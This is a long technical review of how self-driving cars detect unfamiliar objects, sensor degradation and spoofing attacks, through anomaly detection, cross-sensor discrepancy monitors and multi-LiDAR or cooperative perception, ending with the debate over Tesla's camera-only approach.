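Both scores can be low for something the model has never encountered. Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that a classifier's uncertainty reflects how hard it is to choose among the known classes, not whether the object belongs to any of them. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other. An ordinary object can also produce high uncertainty because it is hard to classify.

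Measuring how far a network's internal features for an object lie from those for its training data can still miss unfamiliar objects. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used such a distance to pick out dogs, which the network had never needed to tell apart from cats. The method scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An autoencoder can miss an anomaly by reproducing it too well. Bouman and Heskes give a simple case in which every training example is a pair of equal numbers. The autoencoder learns to reproduce any such pair, so it also reproduces (1000, 1000) perfectly, even if no number in training exceeded 1. They found similar failures with real images.

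In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026) also describe the opposite failure, in which a model with too little capacity loses some of the variety in normal data and raises false alarms. Their remedy is to distort normal examples during training and penalize the model for reproducing the distortions. This improved detection on standard tests, but the theoretical guarantee covers only distortions like those used in training.

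### Chairs and buckets on the road

Testing these methods on a road requires objects that are absent from the training data. Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) recorded such objects with a 128-beam LiDAR and eight cameras for *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*. In 68 of the 70 sequences, the team placed objects such as chairs, buckets and a computer monitor on quiet roads. The other two show objects the team came across while driving. Annotators marked every LiDAR point as normal, anomalous or too uncertain to count. Nineteen sequences form a validation set, and the other 51 form a test set with private labels.

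The task is hard because a scan has around 100,000 points, of which only a few dozen belong to an anomaly. STU counts only objects within 50 metres that return at least five points. Its main measure is average precision, which is high when anomalous points get higher anomaly scores than normal ones. Ranking the points at random would score well below 1%. Another measure is the share of normal points that are flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of anomalous points.

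The first results were poor. Networks often confidently gave anomalies a familiar label, as we would expect from Li and colleagues' argument. For example, one network labelled a chair on the road "other-vehicle".

Later methods did much better, partly by training on invented anomalies. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) creates them by raising points in normal scans. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) raises patches of ground into irregular bumps, and also corrects for networks being more confident about some classes than others. These are results on the validation set, including two other 2026 methods, LIDO and COVAL, and the dual-branch detector described below:

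| Method | Average precision | Normal points flagged when catching 95% of anomalous points |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, a 2025 baseline | 6.94% | 37.34% |
| *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* | 10.68% | 9.60% |
| LIDO | 27.53% | 34.86% |
| *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* | 74.24% | 1.43% |
| COVAL | 89.00% | 0.13% |
| Structured residual reasoning alone | 85.13% | 0.69% |
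| Dual-branch detector | 90.03% | 0.08% |

In a scan of 100,000 points, 37.34% would be about 37,000 false points and 0.08% would be about 80, which is still more points than many of the objects return.

### Finding a pattern in the errors

*Reconstruction-Guided Dual-Branch Learning for LiDAR Anomalous Object Detection* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a detector with two branches. The semantic branch learns the known classes, and its anomaly score depends on them, so a bump that would be normal in a hedge can count as suspicious on a road. The other branch uses a reconstruction method called structured residual reasoning.

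A shared network first describes each small cube of space with a list of features. The reconstruction branch rebuilds this list using six learned patterns of normal scenes, then subtracts the rebuilt list from the original to get a residual *r* of 384 errors. A plain reconstruction score would use only the overall size of *r*, but outdoor scenes vary so much that normal points often have large errors too.

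Structured residual reasoning also considers which errors normally occur together. From normal scans, it estimates the average residual *μ* and the covariance *Σ*, a table of how the errors vary and how strongly each pair is linked. Leaving out a small stabilizing term, the score is

score = (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

Suppose there are only two errors, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The residuals (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same size, but the score is about 1 for (1, 1) and 20 for (1, −1), because (1, −1) breaks the usual pattern.

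The method then averages the score with those from nearby points and up to four earlier scans to make it steadier. Finally, a small network uses the surroundings to predict what kind of feature should be in the middle, and the score rises if the actual feature is unlikely.

Most of the improvement came from the covariance and the earlier scans. Plain reconstruction error had an average precision of 68.87%. Adding the covariance raised it to 76.10%, the earlier scans to 83.59% and the remaining steps to 85.13%. This branch needed no class labels for STU's normal scans, although the shared network had already been trained on labelled data from elsewhere.

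To compare the branches fairly, Jiang and colleagues trained them separately and set each threshold to flag 0.1% of normal points. They counted an object once for every scan it appeared in. The semantic branch missed 678 objects completely, but structured residual reasoning found at least one point in 249 of them (36.73%) and at least half the points in 203. Structured residual reasoning missed 497 objects completely, and the semantic branch found 68 of them (13.68%). Each branch therefore found some objects that the other missed, but both missed 429.

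In 287 scans with no anomalies, structured residual reasoning flagged 24% fewer points than the semantic branch, but still flagged 22,049, or about 77 per scan. After grouping points into objects, the full detector matched 1,531 real anomalies and reported 331 false ones across 1,960 scans, about one for every six scans. Some of the false reports may be real anomalies whose outlines didn't match well enough to count.

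The benefit of training the branches together is unclear. Joint training raised the semantic branch's average precision from 63.89% to 83.31%. But the separately trained branch had reached 87.26% earlier in training and then deteriorated, so stopping sooner would have worked better than joint training. The full detector beats COVAL by only about one percentage point, and it uses earlier scans while COVAL uses one scan at a time.

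### The same task at night and in snow

STU contains only clear daytime scenes. In October, *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark that adds night, cloud, rain and snow. It has 12,661 LiDAR scans from 52 scenes, with images from six cameras. Nineteen scenes contain only known classes, and the other 33, recorded in different places, also contain objects such as ladders, shopping carts and cardboard boxes. An object counts as an anomaly only if it is on or right beside the drivable surface.

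DriveOSS measures how well a method labels known classes, ranks anomalous points above normal ones, and does both at once. LIDO had the best overall balance. It had to flag 32.66% of normal points to catch 95% of anomalous ones, and its average precision was 4.44%. One uncertainty score had a higher average precision, 12.57%, but had to flag every normal point to catch 95% of anomalous ones.

The combined test shows that such an alarm would flag many ordinary points. When Yan and colleagues relabelled every point above LIDO's anomaly threshold as unknown, these false alarms lowered its score for labelling known classes on the test scenes from 40.99% to 22.98%. Of all the points that were either marked unknown or truly anomalous, only 1.07% were both.

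Adding camera images didn't reliably help. In one network, it improved labelling of known classes in normal scenes by 13.46 percentage points but made all five uncertainty scores worse at ranking anomalies.

LIDO also did poorly in the DriveOSS tests, so its weak results were not limited to STU. The tests didn't include COVAL or the other methods that score highest on STU, so they don't show that those methods fail in bad weather.

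### Dirt, fog and glare

Some monitors judge the quality of the sensor's data instead of looking for strange objects. The usual way to detect dirt on a camera is to train a network to mark the blocked parts of the image. *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) uses networks to sort every pixel into four classes, from clear to opaque. The best networks labelled about 94% of pixels correctly.

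Beránek and colleagues also found serious problems in the public data they used, 5,000 images from a set called WoodScape. The images include runs of seven or eight nearly identical frames, and the original division put frames from the same run in both the training and test sets. A network could therefore score well by recognizing scenes from its training data. They fixed the division, but they also found clearly wrong labels on 685 images and inconsistent ones on about 1,375.

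Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, covers twelve kinds of degradation, including fog, glare, motion blur and a blocked lens. The monitor takes a single image and estimates the severity *s* of each kind from 0 to 1. It combines them into a health index:

health = (1 − s₁)^w₁ × (1 − s₂)^w₂ × … × (1 − s₁₂)^w₁₂

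A larger weight *w* makes the index fall faster as severity rises. Fog has a weight of 1.30, so fog of severity 0.3 gives 0.7^1.30, or about 0.63. A blocked lens has the largest weight, 1.84, and the same severity gives about 0.52. Aher calls anything below 0.6 critical. Because the terms are multiplied, one severe problem can lower the index even when everything else is fine.

Real driving data rarely include the severity of fog or glare, so Aher added simulated degradation to clean KITTI images. The monitor therefore learns from degraded images as well as normal ones. Its estimates of the index were off by 0.064 on average.

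Aher's main test was whether the monitor warns before an object detector fails. The test increased the severity of each kind of degradation in steps of 0.1, counting a warning when the index fell below 0.8 and a failure when the detector's accuracy had dropped by a fifth. The detector failed for seven of the twelve kinds, and the warning always came first, by an average of 0.47 on the severity scale. The margin was 0.7 for snow, 0.5 for both fog and a blocked lens, and only 0.1 for motion blur. Three standard measures of image quality and the detector's own confidence gave no early warning. A measure of distance from clean images gave a margin of 0.19.

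These margins are in units of severity, so they don't show how many seconds a driver would have. Some also reflect an overly sensitive monitor. For image compression, the margin was 0.9, so the warning came at a severity of 0.1 or less. At that level, the formula still gives a healthy index of at least 0.92. The monitor also warned about all five kinds of degradation that never made the detector fail, including glare.

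On real photographs of fog, rain and snow, the monitor identified the weather with 84.2% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged across the classes). This doesn't test whether the index is right, because nobody had measured the camera's true condition. *DRIVE-C* (2026) provides 610 driving clips with twelve kinds of degradation, but it labels them with the same index, so it can't test the index either.

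For LiDAR, *When LiDAR Fades, Radar Takes Over* (2026) trains an autoencoder on sequences of normal readings and treats a rising reconstruction error as a sign of dust or similar obscurants. Most of the available data for all these sensors concerns weather. Possenti and colleagues point out that hardware, calibration and software faults are much rarer in public datasets. A monitor that does well in fog may therefore never have been tested on a failing laser or a corrupted image processor. Their 94 software routines add simulated faults to camera, LiDAR and radar recordings.

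### Harmless surprises and convincing fakes

An unusual scene may be harmless. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should catch wrong predictions, and that choosing monitors by how well they detect unusual inputs can favour the wrong one. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) also argues that unfamiliarity is at best a rough guide to error, because networks handle some new inputs well and fail on some ordinary ones. This objection is weaker for objects in the car's path, because a chair there is an obstacle whether or not the network has a class for it. DriveOSS's rule about the drivable surface also excludes most harmless unusual objects.

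A familiar-looking scene may also be false. If the car 8 metres ahead is a fake made by copying points from a real car, a classifier may label it "car" with high confidence and low uncertainty. Detecting the fake requires learning more than the object's shape. Xiao and colleagues' objectness predictor, for example, also learns the density of points at each distance. Structured residual reasoning, which compares an object with its surroundings, might help too, but Jiang and colleagues tested it on physical objects, not on laser attacks.

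The camera's result, an empty road, is just as hard to judge. A glare warning would be a reason to trust the LiDAR and brake, but the absence of a warning wouldn't show that the road is empty, because the camera's detector may have missed the car.

The hardest problem is that the monitor has to judge a degraded sensor using that sensor's own data. A part of a LiDAR scan with no returns could be open sky, a very dark surface or mud on the window. Benchmarks can hide the resulting errors. STU ignores objects with fewer than five points, so a method's score doesn't drop when it misses an object that degradation has reduced to four points.

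Aher replies that degradation leaves its own traces, such as lost contrast or blur, so a monitor can detect fog without detecting the car hidden in it. A monitor can also compare images over time, since mud stays in the same place on the window while the scene moves past. Both methods work best when the sensor degrades gradually and the traces are clear. Tesla's degradation detection system has issued alerts late or not at all, which shows that a camera monitor can fail to detect even poor visibility.

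## Comparing sensors and treating disagreement as a warning

When mud on a LiDAR's window blocks the view ahead, the LiDAR's own data may not show whether a car is standing there, but an image of the same patch of road can. A discrepancy monitor uses this second view.

### The case for a second view

Sensors that use different physics seldom make the same mistake. For example, a black car that absorbs laser pulses still shows up in a daylight camera image. For anything that all the compared sensors can detect, the monitor should miss a fault only if they all make the same mistake at the same place and time.

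Suppose a camera misses 1 in 100 nearby cars, and a LiDAR also misses 1 in 100, for unrelated reasons. Out of 10,000 cars, we would expect only the camera to miss 99, only the LiDAR to miss 99, and both to miss 1. The sensors would therefore disagree about 198 of the 199 cars that at least one of them missed. In practice, some causes make both sensors miss the same car, so the share of missed cars they disagree about will be lower.

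Comparing sensors can also reveal objects that one sensor missed, which most checks on shadows and motion don't catch. A discrepancy monitor can find the missed object in the other sensor's list, as in the deer simulation, where only the radar's list included the deer.

The monitor also doesn't need to know what caused the fault. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* points out that a sensor under attack can report high confidence in wrong output, so its confidence is a poor guide. Checking whether two sensors agree could work better for disturbances missing from the training data.

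### From two data streams to one alarm

The software first lines the data up in time. A spinning LiDAR may take a tenth of a second to complete a scan, while a camera captures an image in a few thousandths. The software picks the image taken closest to when the beams swept the road ahead, then corrects for the car's own movement, which at 35 km/h is about half a metre in 50 milliseconds.

Next, the software projects the LiDAR's points or boxes into the image. Calibration data convert each point into the camera's coordinates. A point *X* metres to the right of the camera, *Y* metres below it and *Z* metres ahead then appears at pixel

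u = f × X/Z + c₁

v = f × Y/Z + c₂

where *f* is the focal length in pixels and (c₁, c₂) is the centre of the image. Suppose the focal length is 720 pixels, the centre is at (620, 190) and the camera sits 1.5 metres above the road. The LiDAR reports a car 8 metres ahead, and the car's rear is 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall. Its edges are 0.9 metres to either side, so they land at 620 ± 81. Its roof is level with the camera and its wheels are 1.5 metres below, so the rectangle runs from 190 down to 325. If the car is real, the image should show it in a rectangle 162 pixels wide and 135 pixels high.

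The monitor then checks whether a camera detection overlaps this rectangle sufficiently, for instance if the area they share is at least half of the total area the two cover. In the example, the camera has no detection there, so the LiDAR's car remains unmatched.

When two boxes do match, the monitor can still compare what the sensors report about the object. The difference, called a residual, can be in position, depth, speed or class. For example, if a car's box widens from 162 to 168 pixels in a tenth of a second, the car has come about 0.29 metres closer, so the gap is closing at roughly 3 metres per second. A radar reading of 10 metres per second would conflict with that estimate.

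A raw difference in metres means little unless we know how accurate the sensors are. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* proposes dividing the difference between the camera's depth *d₁* and the radar's depth *d₂* by the uncertainties *σ₁* and *σ₂* of the two estimates. Leaving out a small stabilizing term, the residual is

e = |d₁ − d₂| / (σ₁ + σ₂)

The same formula works for a LiDAR and doesn't require a detector to have found anything. In the example, the middle of the reported car's rear is 0.75 metres above the road. If the road is really empty, the camera's line of sight through that point meets the road 16 metres away. *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) puts the error of one of the best methods of the time for estimating depth from a single image at around 9%,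 which is 1.44 metres at this distance. With an uncertainty of 0.05 metres for the LiDAR, the residual is 8/1.49, or about 5.4. If the car were real and the camera's estimate were off by half a metre, the residual would be about 0.6. A threshold of 3 would separate the two cases.

The last step is to wait to see whether the conflict persists. If 1 frame in 100 produced a false conflict and the frames were independent, a run of three false conflicts would start about once every million frames, or once every 28 hours at ten frames per second. In practice the frames are not independent, because whatever causes a false conflict in one frame is usually still there in the next.

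Requiring three frames in a row also delays the alarm by at least 0.2 seconds, which leaves less distance for braking. If the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, a 0.2-second delay lowers the highest speed at which it can stop within 8 metres from about 35 km/h to 31 km/h. A monitor could reasonably require fewer consecutive frames for conflicts close to the car.

### When both sensors are right and still disagree

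Two accurate sensors can appear to disagree if the comparison is faulty. Suppose a pedestrian half a metre wide runs across the road at 4 metres per second, and the image is 50 milliseconds older than the scan. In that time the pedestrian moves 0.2 metres. The boxes from the two sensors share a strip 0.3 metres wide and together cover 0.7 metres, so the ratio of shared to total width is 0.43. With a threshold of 0.5, the monitor would find no match for a pedestrian whom both sensors had detected.

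Calibration errors matter more at a distance. Vibration, impacts and heat can shift a sensor slightly after calibration. *Robust Long-Range Perception Against Sensor Misalignment in Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2024 paper mainly about heavy trucks on highways, gives the example of a shift of 5 milliradians (about 0.3 degrees).

That paper calculates that this displaces an object 450 metres away by 2.25 metres, and the LiDAR data no longer match the image at all. At 8 metres the shift is 4 centimetres, which hardly affects the overlap with a car. For a pedestrian half a metre wide, the ratio falls below 0.5 beyond about 33 metres.

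Waiting to see whether a disagreement persists doesn't filter out a calibration error, because the error is present in every frame. But a calibration error shifts every object in the same direction, whereas a ghost object or a missed object usually affects one spot. A monitor that checks for disagreements across the whole scene can therefore report the misalignment as a separate fault. *Cross Modal Matching CNN for Autonomous Driving Sensor Data Monitoring* (2021) takes this approach to timing errors. It trains a network to give matching parts of the image and the LiDAR scan similar numerical descriptions, so that a poor match indicates that the two are out of sync. The tests used KITTI recordings with artificial faults.

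Sensors in different places also have different views. Suppose a child 1.5 metres tall stands 15 metres ahead, behind a wall that is 1.5 metres tall and 10 metres ahead. A LiDAR on the roof, 2 metres above the road, detects the top 25 centimetres of the child over the wall. The camera is level with the top of the wall and cannot see the child. The sensors disagree, although neither has failed. A monitor should compare only places that both sensors can see, so it must work out what blocks each sensor's view as well as where their fields of view overlap.

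Designers could avoid many false conflicts by accepting looser matches between sensors, but a loose match can pair a ghost detection with a real object beside it and hide a real conflict.

### Matching objects, points and depth

In *Seeing is Not Always Believing*, Liu and Park (2021) present LIFE, which combines three checks to detect attacks on perception. The first, object matching, pairs the camera's detections with the LiDAR's in the area ahead of the car. The second tests whether distinctive points in the camera image are consistent with a depth image made from the LiDAR data. The third uses machine learning to predict what a sensor should have recorded and compares the prediction with the data the sensor captured.

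The checks complement one another. Object matching can't reveal a deer that both detectors miss, but the point check doesn't depend on either detector recognizing it. The prediction check uses data from a single sensor, so it can add evidence when the other two checks find a conflict.

The tests of LIFE used LiDAR data and images from a stereo camera (two cameras side by side), but only simple spoofing attacks. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) objects that the tests included no analysis of how well the spoofing worked, and *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on LiDAR, repeats the objection. LIFE is therefore better evidence of how to build such a monitor than of how it would perform against a capable attacker.

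Zhang, Zhang and colleagues compare depth across the whole view. In a stereo pair, the same point on an object appears at slightly different positions in the left and right images. The difference *d*, measured in pixels, is called the disparity, and it gives the depth *z*:

z = f × b / d

where *b* is the distance between the cameras. With a focal length of 720 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, an object 8 metres away has a disparity of 45 pixels, and the road 16 metres away has one of 22.5. The method converts the LiDAR's depths into disparities and subtracts the cameras' disparities from them. A fake car 8 metres ahead would leave a block of errors of around 22 pixels.

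To simulate attacks, the researchers added fake obstacles 2.5 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall to KITTI scans, 6 to 10 metres from the LiDAR. A standard LiDAR detector accepted 986 of 1,000. At 8 metres, such an obstacle covers about 6.5% of a KITTI image, so the errors it creates form a visible bump in the overall distribution. The method looks for such changes, so it can detect damage of any shape anywhere in the view. The researchers also added bright laser spots to camera images, which cut a detector's average precision on cars from 84.62% to 61.53%. The depth comparison can reveal these attacks too, because the spots spoil the cameras' depth estimates.

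The same method works with three cameras and no LiDAR. One camera serves as the reference and is paired with each of the others to give two depth maps. This costs less than adding a LiDAR. Comparing the maps should reveal a dirty lens on one camera, but darkness or a low sun can degrade all three at once.

The recent paper *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* proposes combining three comparisons between the sensors: the depth residual, whether they agree about which parts of the road are occupied, and whether the radar's speeds fit the motion in the images. The car would use the combined score and each sensor's own uncertainty to decide how much to rely on each sensor. If one became unusable, the car would switch to software that relies on the other. The design is based on the paper's fusion experiments but has not been built or tested, so its detection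 and false-alarm rates are unknown.

### Several LiDARs on one car

Many self-driving cars carry several LiDARs with overlapping views. Comparing two LiDARs is simpler than comparing a LiDAR with a camera, because both LiDARs measure distance directly. If one measures the back of a car at 8 metres and the other records nothing closer than 10 metres in the same direction, the monitor can find the conflict without estimating depth or running an object detector.

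In *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks*, Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues (2025) tested how much a second or third LiDAR helps when an attacker tries to hide an object. They simulated 3,115 scenes in a digital copy of Tokyo's Shinjuku district. The first LiDAR sat in the middle of the car's roof. The two-LiDAR version added a second about 7 centimetres above or below it, and the three-LiDAR version added one on each side, 55 centimetres away. The attacker targeted only the central LiDAR.

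One attack moved up to 400 of an object's points between 1 and 3 metres further back. The detector then found only about 30% of vehicles with a single LiDAR, but more than 99% with two or three. The other attack erased every point within an angle of up to 40 degrees, removing about 3,100 points on average at the widest setting. A second LiDAR cut this attack's success rate against vehicles by about 65%, and a third brought the reduction to about 83%.

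The results for pedestrians are much weaker evidence because the detector found fewer than 5% of them even without an attack, which left few for an attack to hide. The researchers blame the low detection rate mainly on a poor fit between the detector's training data and the simulator.

These gains came from fusion, without any monitor. Autoware, the open-source driving software in the experiment, merges the point clouds before detection, as Apollo does. Points from the unaffected LiDARs fill the gap, and the car keeps driving with no sign that one of its sensors is under attack. Lee and colleagues note that software could instead compare the point clouds directly to find inconsistencies. This would keep the benefit of the extra points and also produce a warning. The comparison would do little about fog or a very dark surface, which affect every LiDAR on the car in much the same way.

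### Borrowing another car's view

A second car can supply a view from a different direction. Miroslav Pajic, an engineer quoted in Duke University's *WARNING: Objects in Driverless Car Sensors May Be Closer Than They Appear*, suggests having nearby cars share some of their data, because a physical attack is unlikely to affect many cars at once.

*Cooperative Perception for Safe Control of Autonomous Vehicles under LiDAR Spoofing Attacks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure for checking one car's LiDAR detections against another's. Car A requests the LiDAR scan and position of a neighbouring car, B. For each object a car detects, the software calculates an "occupied area" on the ground, which covers the object and the region it hides from that car's LiDAR. If an object detected by car A lies inside car B's occupied area, it is real or at least possible. If part of it lies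 where car B's LiDAR shows clear road, the procedure treats it as a ghost.

The procedure then removes the points of detected objects and examines those left over. Leftover points may come from an attack that hides something, because the attacker has to put false points in front of the real object. If car B can see that some of these points lie on clear road, the procedure identifies this kind of attack. If all the points lie in an area that car B can't see, the cause could be a laser attack or an object whose shape makes the detector miss it. The car then keeps clear of the area occupied from both viewpoints.

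The researchers simulated two cars 20 metres apart in four scenarios. One had no attack, and another had a ghost 8 metres in front of car A. In the other two, false points hid a pedestrian 12 metres in front of car A. Car B could see part of the false cluster in one of these, but the pedestrian completely blocked its view of the cluster in the other. The procedure gave the right answer in all four scenarios, which shows that the logic works, but four are too few to estimate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate.

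Car B's view would also settle the example of the car 8 metres ahead, if car B is in the right place and its data are correct. The procedure assumes that only one attack is under way and that laser spoofing affects only one car. Accurate positions matter too, because an error of 1 degree in the cars' relative heading displaces a point 20 metres away by 35 centimetres. Data sent over a radio link also arrive late. Using the conflict as a warning is less risky than deleting an object from the car's picture because another car doesn't see it.

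### How fusion can hide a conflict

A fusion system can resolve a conflict between sensors, correctly or wrongly, without reporting it. In *VaLID* (2024), for example, a small neural network checks each LiDAR box against the camera's detections, and the system keeps only the verified boxes. This removes many false detections. But if glare hides a real car from the camera, the same rule could delete the LiDAR's correct detection. A discrepancy monitor would leave the conflict unresolved and raise an alarm.

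The experiments in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* show how one-sided fusion can be. The researchers tested five fusion algorithms, two for detecting objects and three for estimating depth, on nuScenes recordings. They disturbed the camera images in eight ways: three kinds of ordinary blur, four kinds of motion blur and the distortion from an extra lens. They disturbed the radar data in three ways, by falsifying distances, adding false points and removing real ones. Only one sensor was disturbed at a time. This table gives results for both object detectors, RADIANT and CRN, and for Cam&mmWave, the depth estimator that suffered most from camera blur:

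| Disturbance | RADIANT's detection accuracy | CRN's detection accuracy | Cam&mmWave's depth error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera: strongest Gaussian blur | −25% | −25% | +417% |
| Camera: weakest vertical motion blur | −20% | −14% | +251% |
| Radar: distances wrong by 200% | −4% | −8% | +13% |
| Radar: 50% extra false points | −2% | −7% | +2% |
| Radar: 70% of points removed | −3% | −3% | +3% |

Each percentage is relative to the same algorithm's result on undisturbed data. The strengths of the camera and radar disturbances aren't directly comparable, but losing 70% of the radar points did less harm than the mildest motion blur.

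The researchers attribute this to the design of the algorithms. The object detectors commonly propose objects from the camera image first, then keep only the radar points that fit those proposals. This protects against false radar points, but if blur hides a car from the camera, fusion may also discard the radar's echoes from that car because they match nothing in the image. A monitor can use those echoes as evidence of the missed car only if it reads the radar data before this filtering.

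*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2023) found that the camera-LiDAR fusion methods of the time could fail when the LiDAR malfunctioned. Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tested how camera and LiDAR faults affect a whole driving system. They ran Apollo in a simulator with 16 kinds of camera fault and 8 kinds of LiDAR fault, using 100 traffic scenarios for each. A search algorithm adjusted the details of each fault to make it as harmful as possible. They counted only scenarios in which the car drove safely without the fault. Violations included collisions, obstructing other traffic, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination.

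These are the average numbers of scenarios out of 100 in which comparable faults caused violations:

| Fault | In the camera | In the LiDAR |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted out of position | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor displaced | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Rain or snow on the sensor | 10.2 (rain), 22.6 (snow) | 85.8 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |
| Noise from faulty electronics | 33.3 | 51.0 |

Because the search looked for harmful settings, the numbers don't measure how often such faults cause trouble on real roads. But the researchers recreated a selection of the simulated violations with a real car running Apollo, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users, and many occurred again. On average, 82% of the cases with a tilted LiDAR led to a violation, as did 60% of those with a partly covered camera lens. The highest rate, 92%, came from strong light shining into both sensors, where neither is a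 reliable check on the other.

Comparing sensors should catch a tilted LiDAR, since its boxes no longer line up with objects in the camera image. Tian and colleagues measured how the car behaved, not whether its sensors visibly disagreed, so their results don't show how often a monitor would have helped. But they do show that an alarm alone is only a rough indication of danger. Tilting the camera by the same angle would produce much the same mismatch, yet Apollo tolerated a tilted camera in more than 99% of scenarios.

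Comparing the camera with LiDAR would not detect one of the camera faults, a colour shift, because LiDAR doesn't record the colour of traffic lights. When the shift gave the image a reddish tint, Apollo mistook green lights for red and stopped at the intersection. With a yellowish tint, it mistook yellow lights for green and drove through. A second camera could have revealed the error, provided its colours had not shifted in the same way.

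## The argument that extra sensors add confusion

Tesla's leaders argue that removing the sensors that cause conflicting readings makes a car safer. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in May 2021 and short-range ultrasonic sensors in 2022, and its driving software now relies on cameras.

### "Which one wins?"

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in public posts in August 2025 that LiDAR and radar "reduce safety due to sensor contention". He asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving and I have the DMs* (2025) reproduces the posts.

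The car 8 metres ahead is an example of sensor contention, in which two sensors conflict and the software needs a rule for choosing between them. Musk argues that the rule will sometimes choose the wrong sensor, so an extra sensor can introduce errors that would not occur with cameras alone.

Whether the extra sensor does more harm than good depends on the rule for handling conflicts between sensors. Suppose a camera is wrong about whether something is in the car's path in 1 of every 1,000 cases, a radar is wrong in 1 of every 100, and their errors are independent. In 100,000 cases, we would expect only the camera to be wrong 99 times, only the radar 999 times, and both once, so the sensors would conflict 1,098 times.

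| Rule | Wrong answers in 100,000 cases |
|---|---|
| No radar | 100 |
| In a conflict, always follow the camera | 100 |
| In a conflict, pick a sensor at random | 550 |
| In a conflict, always follow the radar | 1,000 |
| In a conflict, follow the radar only if the camera shows signs of trouble | 60 |

The last row assumes that signs of trouble, such as glare, appear in 50 of the 99 cases where only the camera is wrong and in 10 of the 999 where only the radar is wrong.

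Musk's worry is justified if the software has a poor rule for choosing between the sensors, since picking at random is much worse than having no radar. But because software can always ignore the radar, adding it can't lower the best result engineers could achieve, though it can lower the result they actually get. To benefit from the radar, they need to know when the camera is unreliable, and learned quality monitors can help with that. Engineers can also answer Musk's question formally with the theory of fault diagnosis, which covers the checks a system needs to trace a fault to one sensor.

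The argument gets stronger as cameras improve. In May 2021, Musk wrote in a private message to Electrek's editor, Fred Lambert, "Vision has become so good that radar actually reduces signal/noise." In the example, the radar is right in 9% of conflicts. If the camera were wrong only once in 10,000 cases, that share would fall to about 1%, and a rule for when to trust the radar would have to be very selective.

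In the same exchange, however, Musk conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed. His objection was therefore to the quality of the radar available to Tesla, not to the use of a second kind of sensor. Lambert pointed to existing high-resolution radars and got no reply. According to Electrek, such radars are now common in self-driving cars.

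Experiments with Baidu's Apollo software give some support to Musk's argument. When Tian and colleagues tilted the simulated car's LiDAR, the car committed a violation in 95 of 100 scenarios, even though its camera was working. An extra sensor is another part that can fail, and software that relies heavily on it may not recover.

But removing the radar also removes a warning. In the example, 99 of the camera's 100 errors conflict with the radar's readings. Without the radar, the car would have no second sensor to contradict the camera. A discrepancy monitor is useful even when it can't tell which sensor is right, because the car can slow down while it gathers more evidence. However, 91% of the alarms in this example would come from the radar's mistakes.

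A camera-only car can still have sensor contention, because two cameras with overlapping views can give conflicting depth estimates. The software then needs a rule for resolving the conflict.

### Do cameras hold enough information?

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's vice president of AI, makes the separate claim that sensors other than cameras are unnecessary. At the ScaledML conference on 29 January 2026, Elluswamy said that self-driving "is not a sensor problem, it's an AI problem", as New India Abroad reported. In the longer quotation published by Finviz, Elluswamy added that the cameras already have enough information and that the difficulty is extracting it.

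The transcript of the talk *Ashok Elluswamy* (2026) describes how Tesla tries to extract it. A single neural network takes in video from eight 5-megapixel cameras and produces steering and acceleration commands. With 30 seconds of history, the network has to reduce roughly two billion tokens (small units of data) to two numbers. Such a network can easily learn accidental patterns, so it needs many examples of rare events. Tesla picks these out from a fleet that can produce 500 years of driving data every day. In one clip, the vehicle ahead changes lanes oddly, and the car brakes in response before that vehicle skids into a barrier.

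Elluswamy prefers a single network because separate modules lose information. For instance, a perception module can't easily pass on every detail of how uncertain its measurements were. This is a fair criticism of late fusion and of any monitor that compares only finished lists of objects. But it concerns software design, and a single network could also take in LiDAR and radar data. Tesla's network already combines video with sound, the car's speed and its steering.

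The claim that cameras capture enough information is hardest to defend in glare, fog and dust, because no software can find a car in an image that contains no trace of it. Tesla's answer is to get more information from the camera, and on an earnings call in April 2025 it described a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

Supporters of cameras also point out that humans drive using their eyes. Electrek reports that John Krafcik, Waymo's former chief executive, rejects the comparison because he considers human vision much more capable than a car's.

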